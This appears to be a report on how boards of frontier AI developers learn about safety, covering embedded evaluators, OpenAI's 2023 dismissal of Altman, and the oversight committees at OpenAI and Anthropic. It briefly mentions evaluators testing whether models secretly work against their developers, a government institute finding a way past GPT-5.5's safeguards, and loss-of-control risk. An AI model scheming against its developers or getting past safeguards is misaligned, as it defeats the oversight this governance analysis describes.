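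The result is less discouraging for boards than it first appears. The visitors and staff identified 1,245 safety problems, about 19 per area, so the programme seems to have been quite good at bringing problems to senior managers' attention. The nurses' belief that things were getting better fell, but a nurse who has just spent an hour listing hazards may rate her ward lower even if it is no more dangerous. The hospitals refused to share their incident records, so nobody knows whether the wards became safer.

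A visiting director would probably find it harder than a hospital executive to fix the problems staff raise. A chief executive can order a larger medication room on the spot, while a director who hears that testers need another week must persuade management. Singer later advised hospitals not fully committed to such visits to do something else, warning in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that asking about problems and then doing nothing creates a "negative spiral". A board that visits a laboratory should therefore report back to the people it talked to, even if only to say that management refused.

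### Hospital boards that ask about quality

Boards can also influence safety from a distance through what they ask for. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) surveyed hospitals in the United States and England for *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*. Where boards paid more attention to the quality of care, managers monitored it better. Boards that made better use of quality figures had managers who were better at setting targets and running operations. According to the trade publisher Relias Media, hospitals with above-median boards averaged 2.98 for management, against 2.70 for the others. A board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score 0.297 standard deviations higher. If that is a simple correlation, board scores account for about 9% of the variation in management scores between hospitals.

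Relias Media overstates the evidence by calling the effect proven, since good hospitals may attract both good directors and good managers. A broader review of 25 studies, *What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care?*, found about as many null results as positive ones. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and those with a serious risk reported positive results more often.

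The kind of attention may matter more than the amount. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarises a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues. Hospitals whose boards had a quality committee scored 6.2 on an index of deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were, against 7.9 for those without one. Hospitals that put quality on the agenda of board meetings scored 6.5, against 8.6 for those that did not. But hospitals that told the board what staff had done to correct things after an accident or error did not score significantly differently from those that did not (7.0 against 6.6). These are also correlations, and the last comparison could be chance, but it is at least consistent with what happened at Boeing, where, after the first crash, management told the directors about the planned software fix and they did not press for more.

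### Evaluators inside the company

Hospital boards can compare their figures with those of other hospitals. An AI developer's directors have few such benchmarks, though outside evaluators can partly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for using them. But most evaluators test a model briefly before its release and see little of how the company made it or uses it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model will behave elsewhere.

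The company can also change the model after outsiders have tested it. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a technique that got past all of them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly. A director who had read only that a government body tested the safeguards would have had the wrong impression of how well the final version had been checked.

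Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside the developer, could address some of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included outside evaluation. According to Anthropic, the evaluators would have access much like an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. A director with that access would have nearly everything this report calls operational contact.

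Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. Anthropic has since said it is giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

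OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
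| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators will see much that ordinary outside testers don't, such as unreleased models, training data and records of what OpenAI's monitoring has flagged. They will still have far less access than employees. thezvi points out that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that nobody is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The lack of checks on those commitments matters most for a board, since directors have to judge management as well as the models.

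It isn't clear that the board will hear from any of these people directly. The terms for OpenAI's evaluators cover what they may publish and mention OpenAI's researchers as an audience, but none of the terms thezvi quotes gives evaluators a right to address the directors. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' reporting are unsettled. Unless the companies arrange otherwise, a director might learn of a serious finding from management's summary, or from the published report months later.

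Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles redaction sensibly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This reasonably protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also keeps a good deal of unverified information out of what Apollo publishes, including the doubts of a tester who can't yet prove anything. A board could hear those doubts in confidence if the contract allowed it.

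Evaluators depend on AI developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that might lose access later has a reason to be tactful, even if the developer doesn't pay it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, which would seem to rule out Accenture. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. But the AI Security Institute doesn't need OpenAI's money, and it still couldn't check the final version of GPT-5.5.

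Companies also pay the accountants who audit them. American law addresses this conflict of interest at listed companies by having the audit committee, rather than management, appoint the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. A board safety committee could do the same for evaluators. The evaluator would still depend on the company, but the chief executive could no longer end the arrangement over a report he disliked. This would offer less protection to an evaluator that mainly worried about losing the company's goodwill towards the evaluator's other projects.

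### People who work for the board

A board can also hire its own analysts. Three working 1,800 hours a year each would put in 5,400 hours, compared with about 3,000 for ten outside directors at 300 hours each. The analysts could read incident logs every day, sit with the testing team and give directors a two-page briefing before a meeting. They would also get to know the staff. If a tester were worried about a release, an analyst who had worked beside him for a year could tell the directors something an email would leave out, such as whether he worried about every release.

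None of the studies here tests this arrangement on boards, so the case for it rests on reasoning. It could fail if managers delay access to a system or leave analysts out of the conversation where the real decision is made. The analysts may also come to think like the team they sit with, or start hoping for a job on it. The board could rotate them every couple of years, but each new analyst would need months to learn the work.

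Using several channels at once should help, but less than it seems to if the same thing can block them all. If the head of safety, the confidential line and an embedded evaluator each have an even chance of bringing a given problem to the board, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight (0.5³). If all three depend on whether the same few testers are too afraid to talk, the board will miss it about half the time. Automatic access to test records is therefore valuable even when the people involved seem trustworthy, because logs can go straight to the board's analysts without anyone having to speak up.

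### Going around the chief executive

Chief executives can fairly object that directors who talk to staff may undermine management. If a director tells a tester that she shares his concern about a release, he may take it as an order to keep testing. The chief executive is then answerable for a delay he never approved, and staff learn to take any decision they dislike to the board. Directors would then be helping to run the project they are meant to monitor, which would break down Fama and Jensen's separation of the two roles.

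Boards already do something similar in finance, where audit committees talk to auditors without management present and are not seen as taking over management's job. The usual remedy is a rule that directors may ask staff anything but give instructions only to the chief executive. The hospital study gives some support to that limit on instructions, since problems needed a senior manager who was responsible for fixing them. Directors could collect the facts themselves, then ask the chief executive to assign each problem to a named person with a deadline.

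A harder problem is that people may adapt to these checks. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less. Managers who know that the head of safety meets the directors alone every month may start telling her less too, and the information would then stop with them instead of with the chief executive. Engineers who know that a director's analyst reads the incident log may write less alarming entries. A board would have trouble noticing this, because the log would also have fewer alarming entries if the models were getting safer.

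Regular contact probably provokes less of this than contact in a crisis. If directors ask to see the head of safety alone for the first time in three years, people will assume that the chief executive is in trouble, and he will prepare accordingly. If they have met with her every month since she took the job, he has much less to react to.

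## What did OpenAI's board not know before November 2023?

In the autumn of 2023, two senior executives at OpenAI complained about the chief executive, Sam Altman, directly to the outside directors. The board dismissed him that November and agreed within a week to take him back. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so the public probably knows more about this board than about any other at a frontier AI developer.

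OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a fast-growing business, and its directors had a duty to its mission rather than to shareholders. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that she had hoped this structure would resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The board had six members by November 2023, and three worked at the company: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who studies the risks of AI at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. At most large American companies the chief executive is the only insider on the board, so on paper OpenAI's directors had unusually good access to the work.

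The testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder, who claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. In May 2026 the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the dismissal didn't settle whether Altman had misled his directors. Most of the witnesses also had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Sutskever had left to found another AI company, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Altman answered "I do not think so" when he was asked in court whether he had misled people in business, according to DW.

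### Three things directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner first said publicly in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in 2026, adding that it hadn't surprised her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to courtroom reports by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports similar testimony from McCauley.

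"The board" in these accounts must mean the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about the ChatGPT launch, but apparently none of them told the rest of the board.

A defender of Altman could say he had a reasonable excuse for not asking the board's permission to launch ChatGPT, since it was closely related to models that outside developers could already use and mainly added a new way of talking to one. But that is a weak excuse for not telling the board at all, since an email would have taken a minute. Toner has explained the silence in two ways, either of which could cause a board to miss a launch. In court, she said it made her think Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company. In the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said it showed how quickly companies make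 decisions under competitive pressure.

Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said Altman never told the board that he owned it, although he described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. A forum discussion of her interview, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, quotes an explanation that he owned the fund because putting it in his name was the easiest way to set it up. One commenter suggested that the arrangement might have been a stopgap that gave him no real financial interest, while another doubted that speed was the only reason. The fund's legal documents would have named its owner, so directors wouldn't have needed to visit a laboratory to find out.

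Her third complaint, the most directly relevant to technical work, was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO (2024)* quotes her as saying this made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked.

Sworn testimony at the trial described a related episode, though this one involved what Altman told an executive. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's.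 To be safe, she made sure the model was reviewed (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, which conflicts with Murati's account. She said that Altman tried to skip a check, which is bad in itself, but that an executive insisted on it, so the check stayed in place.

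| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Sworn testimony from three former directors | Well supported |
| Altman owned the Startup Fund | Toner's statement, and an explanation that accepts it | Ownership agreed; his real financial interest disputed |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner's statement | Alleged |
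| Altman misreported the legal department's view to Murati | Murati's sworn testimony | Alleged under oath; Altman doesn't think he has misled people |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | A contention by Musk's lawyer | Conflicts with Murati's testimony |
| Altman misled directors about one another | Accounts by Toner and McCauley | Alleged; earlier press reports agree |

The last claim dates from the autumn of 2023, when Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. McCauley reportedly testified that Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner off the board. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal account in which Altman's manoeuvres against Toner led the directors to question his integrity. If so, he lost their trust over a statement they could check by ringing McCauley. Outside directors had no easy way to test what he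 said about a safety process.

Altman may also have had a fair reason to want Toner off the board. Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her.

### How the complaints reached the directors

Sutskever acted first, approaching Toner with his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Toner said in an interview that in October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). Sutskever gave the fullest account of what followed in a deposition on 1 October 2025. A reader of the forum LessWrong posted part of it as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

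After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one or all of them (most likely D'Angelo, he thought) asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo with screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

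Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. During that year, at least some of the other directors didn't know he had serious doubts about Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may tell a strict board less. Sutskever, who worked under the chief executive, told a friendly board less because he expected it to take Altman's side.

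Most of the memo was second-hand. Its claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour was based on what Murati said another executive had told her. Sutskever didn't speak to that executive or to Kwon. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked why he hadn't talked to the people the memo named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but didn't know whether anyone had.

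He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, a flagship model, had gone through the deployment safety board, even though he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, with an office in the building. He would have known if every director had received a list of the reviews. He didn't really know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review either. He said that "back then, I thought I knew it", but only second-hand.

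Toner argues that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and that only the accumulation persuaded the directors. This argument has some merit. If each of ten unrelated incidents has an 80% chance of being innocent, the chance that all ten are innocent is about 11% (0.8^10). But the calculation fails if one person supplied most of the evidence, because a single misunderstanding or grudge could then affect all ten. It also fails if that person picked the ten worst exchanges out of thousands, since almost any busy executive's messages would then look suspicious. Directors could have reduced both problems by speaking to the other witnesses.

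The known complaints had relatively little to do with the technology. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". The two executives had years of contact with the work, but they mainly brought the directors evidence about whether to believe Altman.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

- **17 November 2023 (Friday):** The board dismisses Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it, and removes him and Brockman as directors. Brockman then quits as president. Murati becomes interim chief executive.
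- **18 and 19 November:** The company tells staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance or anything to do with safety. Directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic, which founders on practical obstacles. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, replaces Murati.
- **20 November:** Hundreds of employees have by now signed a letter asking the board to resign, as Fortune (2023) reported that day.
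- **21 November:** The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stays as a director, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board. Bret Taylor becomes chairman and Larry Summers, a former U.S. treasury secretary, joins him.
- **8 December:** A committee of Taylor and Summers hires the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.
- **March 2024:** WilmerHale finishes, and Altman rejoins the board with three new directors.

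*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that there were eventually over 750 signatures, and that the signers threatened to resign and join Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. It had no power to overrule the board, but it could offer the staff jobs, which made their threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the directors during the crisis. Zilis recalled him saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

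OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer appalled staff, but it was the only one that preserved the board's bargaining power, because the threat could sway only directors who objected to the company's destruction. Sutskever did object, and he signed the petition to bring Altman back.

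### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, which supports the old board on some points, the directors acted within their broad discretion, and their public statement accurately recounted their decision and reasons. WilmerHale also found that they believed dismissing Altman would ease the company's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

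WilmerHale's findings against the board mostly concern how it dismissed Altman. The board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board's decision did not come from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what the company told investors and customers.

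Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return and said they had full confidence in him and Brockman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the affair was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Toner also attributes the dismissal to lost trust, not to a dispute over a dangerous product. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported that Shear, after asking why the board had acted, wrote that it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. This is consistent with Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information, because a director can stop believing what a chief executive says about safety reviews without thinking that any particular model is unsafe.

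OpenAI's summary doesn't mention ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund or what Altman told directors about safety processes, so it neither confirms nor refutes Toner's claims about them. OpenAI did not publish the full report, which troubled Zilis more than anything else about the affair. The finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal also sets a low bar, because boards are rarely obliged to dismiss anyone and often replace chief executives for less than dishonesty.

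The review's timing is also awkward, because OpenAI had rehired Altman before commissioning it, and a different conclusion would have reopened the crisis. But Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, and WilmerHale had far more evidence than the old board had gathered. The criticism of the board's process is also hard to dismiss, because both Sutskever's and Murati's testimony supports it. Although Sutskever's memo was full of her screenshots, Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

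After the review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees (its safety committee came later). The hotline and the tighter policy address problems that the former directors had complained about, or very similar ones.

### Information, expertise or power?

The outside directors learned things late, and distance may have contributed. Sutskever had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently in 2023 before he raised his concerns, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. If the directors had met him and Murati alone every quarter, they might have heard the complaints a year earlier and had time to check them.

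But distance from the company can't fully explain what the board didn't know, because half the directors worked at OpenAI. Fama and Jensen expected top managers on a board to tell it about one another. One of OpenAI's three inside directors eventually did, after he had counted the votes, and his complaints were about the other two. The inside directors knew the work, but the outside directors still depended on them choosing to share what they knew.

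A lack of technical expertise seems the least likely explanation. One of the world's leading AI scientists voted for the dismissal, and directors don't need to understand machine learning to see whether a model went through a review. Expertise would have mattered more if the directors had got as far as judging the reviews. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety.

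Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it recruited directors who had run or advised large organisations. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

The board had all the formal power it needed to dismiss the chief executive, and it did so, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. Most of the company's employees threatened to resign, whereas Blue Bell's directors had given way when just one man did. OpenAI's board also seems to have had few options between asking the chief executive questions and firing him. A rule that no model could be released without a recorded safety review, for example, would have let the board enforce a specific demand without putting the whole company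 at risk.

We don't know how far any of this applies elsewhere, because few companies have a nonprofit board, a staff so attached to its chief executive and a wealthy partner ready to hire everyone. The witnesses were also recalling events two or more years old, in a lawsuit where their testimony could help or hurt people they had fallen out with. One case is enough to disprove the idea that insiders on a board will always keep it informed, but not to estimate how often they fail to. It also provides little evidence on whether a better-informed board would have made OpenAI's models safer, since nobody has traced an accident to the things these directors say they didn't know.

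But the board's power depended on its information. The directors' best evidence came in confidence from two executives, one of whom feared leaks so much that he sent his evidence in a disappearing email. When staff asked why Altman had gone, the board had little it could show them, and within days both executives wanted him back. If the directors had held their own records, such as minutes of what Altman told them about a safety review and a copy of the reviewers' log, they could have let anyone who asked compare the two.

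## What can AI developers' boards see and decide today?

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they had no safety committee and few options between asking questions and firing him. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a board committee that oversees the safety of their models, and executives of six companies have promised the White House that their boards will have one. But a board with a safety committee may still not see a bad test result before a release, or may see it and be unable to delay the release.

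### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text is a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company commits itself to four layers of checks:

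- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets any faults fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

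This arrangement resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside check added. That check might have helped at Boeing, where engineers' safety concerns never reached the directors. A committee that hears separately from the testers, the internal auditors and an outside evaluator has three chances to learn of a problem, as long as no single executive edits all three reports.

The promise is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or set a single method of testing. The fourth layer sets no schedule for the reports, doesn't require anyone on the committee to understand them, and doesn't mention delaying a release. A committee could therefore satisfy the promise's terms by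 meeting twice a year and reading ten slides from each team.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. His view seems fair if companies treat the accord as a minimum. The signatories agreed to meet and work out common standards, and they acknowledged in the text that its steps may one day become law.

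Some of the accord may already be close to law, at least for companies incorporated in Delaware. Its fourth layer closely resembles the board-level monitoring that Delaware's Supreme Court described in the Blue Bell case. If a court applied that ruling to AI models, a developer's directors would owe the company a good-faith attempt at such monitoring, whether or not their chief executive had signed the accord. A shareholder who sued after an accident could probably also use the accord to argue that the directors knew what a proper reporting system looked like.

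California's SB 53 binds large developers, but it requires less of their boards. Directors must receive quarterly reports, but these cover employee complaints rather than test results, so directors learn nothing from them unless an employee complains.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review how the company handled safety and security. That September, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations and said the SSC would become an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was to chair it. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the only outside director to keep his seat after the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former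 general counsel of Sony.

The 2024 terms give the SSC much that the old board lacked. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It gets regular reports on current and future models, and on what OpenAI's monitoring finds after a release. It approves the framework that sets the criteria for a launch. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns, so a director who wants more testing no longer has to threaten to dismiss anyone.

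Most of this information still comes through management. Helen Toner complained that Altman had given the old board inaccurate information about safety processes, and a briefing by company leaders could be inaccurate too. The SSC also has "regular engagement" with representatives of OpenAI's safety and security teams. That might be a private talk with the engineers who ran a test, or a presentation by staff whom an executive picked. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which, and it doesn't mention a right to open test records or incident logs.

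The announcement gives one example of the SSC using its right to information. Before OpenAI launched its o1 model, the committee reviewed the model's safety test results and the criteria OpenAI used to judge it fit for release. Reviewing the criteria is sensible, because a good score means little if someone lowered the pass mark after seeing it. OpenAI doesn't mention any change or delay resulting from the review.

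In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, making him the committee's second AI researcher. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems pursue what people intend, known as alignment. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His appointment largely answers Rosie Campbell's worry that the directors who arrived after the 2023 crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

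Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that tests frontier models. He has promised to recuse himself from all of the center's model evaluations and from any of its work involving OpenAI. These recusals apply only to his government role, so he can still judge OpenAI's releases for the SSC. But both roles are demanding, and he will need a good deal of time to read more than the summaries.

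### Two boards at one company

Christiano and the SSC belong to the Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that contains most of OpenAI's business. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The SSC oversees safety and security at both the Foundation and the Group.

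Christiano attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and Kolter has observation rights there too. The role may still be useful, because an observer can hear executives make the commercial case for a release date, then take any doubts to the SSC, which has a say over the release. But unless observers also talk to the people who did the work, they learn only what managers choose to tell the Group's directors.

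OpenAI adopted this structure when it reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its plans over a year. OpenAI made commitments to them in connection with those reviews, and the Foundation says their involvement strengthened its governance. It is probably harder for OpenAI to weaken the arrangement quietly than if the company had designed it alone.

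Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen their oversight. The Foundation also praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He didn't think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though he was encouraged that the other members of the SSC and OpenAI's leaders were taking the risk seriously.

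Christiano's reasons for worry also point to a gap in the SSC's powers, at least as OpenAI described them in 2024. He fears that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve very quickly as a result. That would happen inside the company, possibly months before customers saw the model, so a committee that could only delay releases would act too late. The SSC also oversees the processes that guide development, so it could object earlier, but the 2024 announcement explicitly gives it the power to delay only releases.

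Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by behaviour and results they can verify. It's a good standard, but outsiders would struggle to apply it to a committee that meets in private. A reader who commented on his statement wanted written conditions for stopping and restarting work, independent access to the evidence, and protection for staff who disagree. OpenAI could publish its conditions for stopping and restarting work without revealing technical secrets.

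### Who decides at Anthropic?

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Neither made his career in machine learning. Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and White House deputy chief of staff, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board.

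Narasimhan's background may be relevant because a drug company's leaders regularly decide whether trial results are good enough to go ahead with a product that could kill people. But drug trials follow settled rules and regulators check the results, whereas a test for dangerous abilities in an AI model may be a few months old, with nobody sure what a pass means. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for directors with banking experience on banks' risk committees. Anthropic's committee has no obvious equivalent, so it depends more on someone to interpret the tests.

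Anthropic made more of its decision-making visible when it filed a prospectus with American regulators on 26 October 2026, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the release process in the prospectus. The company's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use. The safety and risk committee helps oversee this process.

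Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of management, make the final decision on whether the risk assessments are adequate and whether the resulting plans to develop or release a model can go ahead. Directors normally have no vote on these decisions.

The one exception applies when Anthropic's plan relies heavily on the argument that its model, though dangerous, adds little danger because rival models already pose much the same risk. In that case, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects many of the directors, must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

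This argument deserves the extra scrutiny because every developer can make it by pointing to the others. If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the risk. All three may be right, so all three models stay on sale. If each company then releases a model slightly more dangerous than its rivals' latest, the danger keeps rising even though no single increase looks large.

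But management has a good deal of control over whether the exception applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 2.8% with a rival's model and 3% with Anthropic's new model before any safeguards. If the company argued that the new model adds only 0.2 percentage points to what criminals can already achieve, the report would go to the board and the trust. If it argued instead that its safeguards bring the figure back down to about 1%, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. If the report uses both arguments, someone has to judge whether it relies "heavily" on the comparison with rivals. Sharma's question about who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds matters in cases like this.

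The board could still order a delay in the other cases without any special rule, but it would have to know that there was something to delay. The exception is valuable mainly because it requires that the directors receive a document before a decision, while most other risk decisions can go ahead without one.

Sharma calls these rules "substantive safeguards". They cover plans for both development and release, while OpenAI's 2024 power to delay doesn't clearly cover both. He also asks how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. As he describes the policy, the board and the trust must both approve a plan that falls under the exception, which suggests that either can block it.

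### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because it didn't think being a public benefit corporation was enough. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but doesn't make them answerable to the public if they choose profit. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic looks for expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

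Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has a background in law, governance and international affairs. When he joined, Anthropic said that the trust selects directors and advises the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI, and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Consulting the company is a natural way to find suitable people, but it also gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

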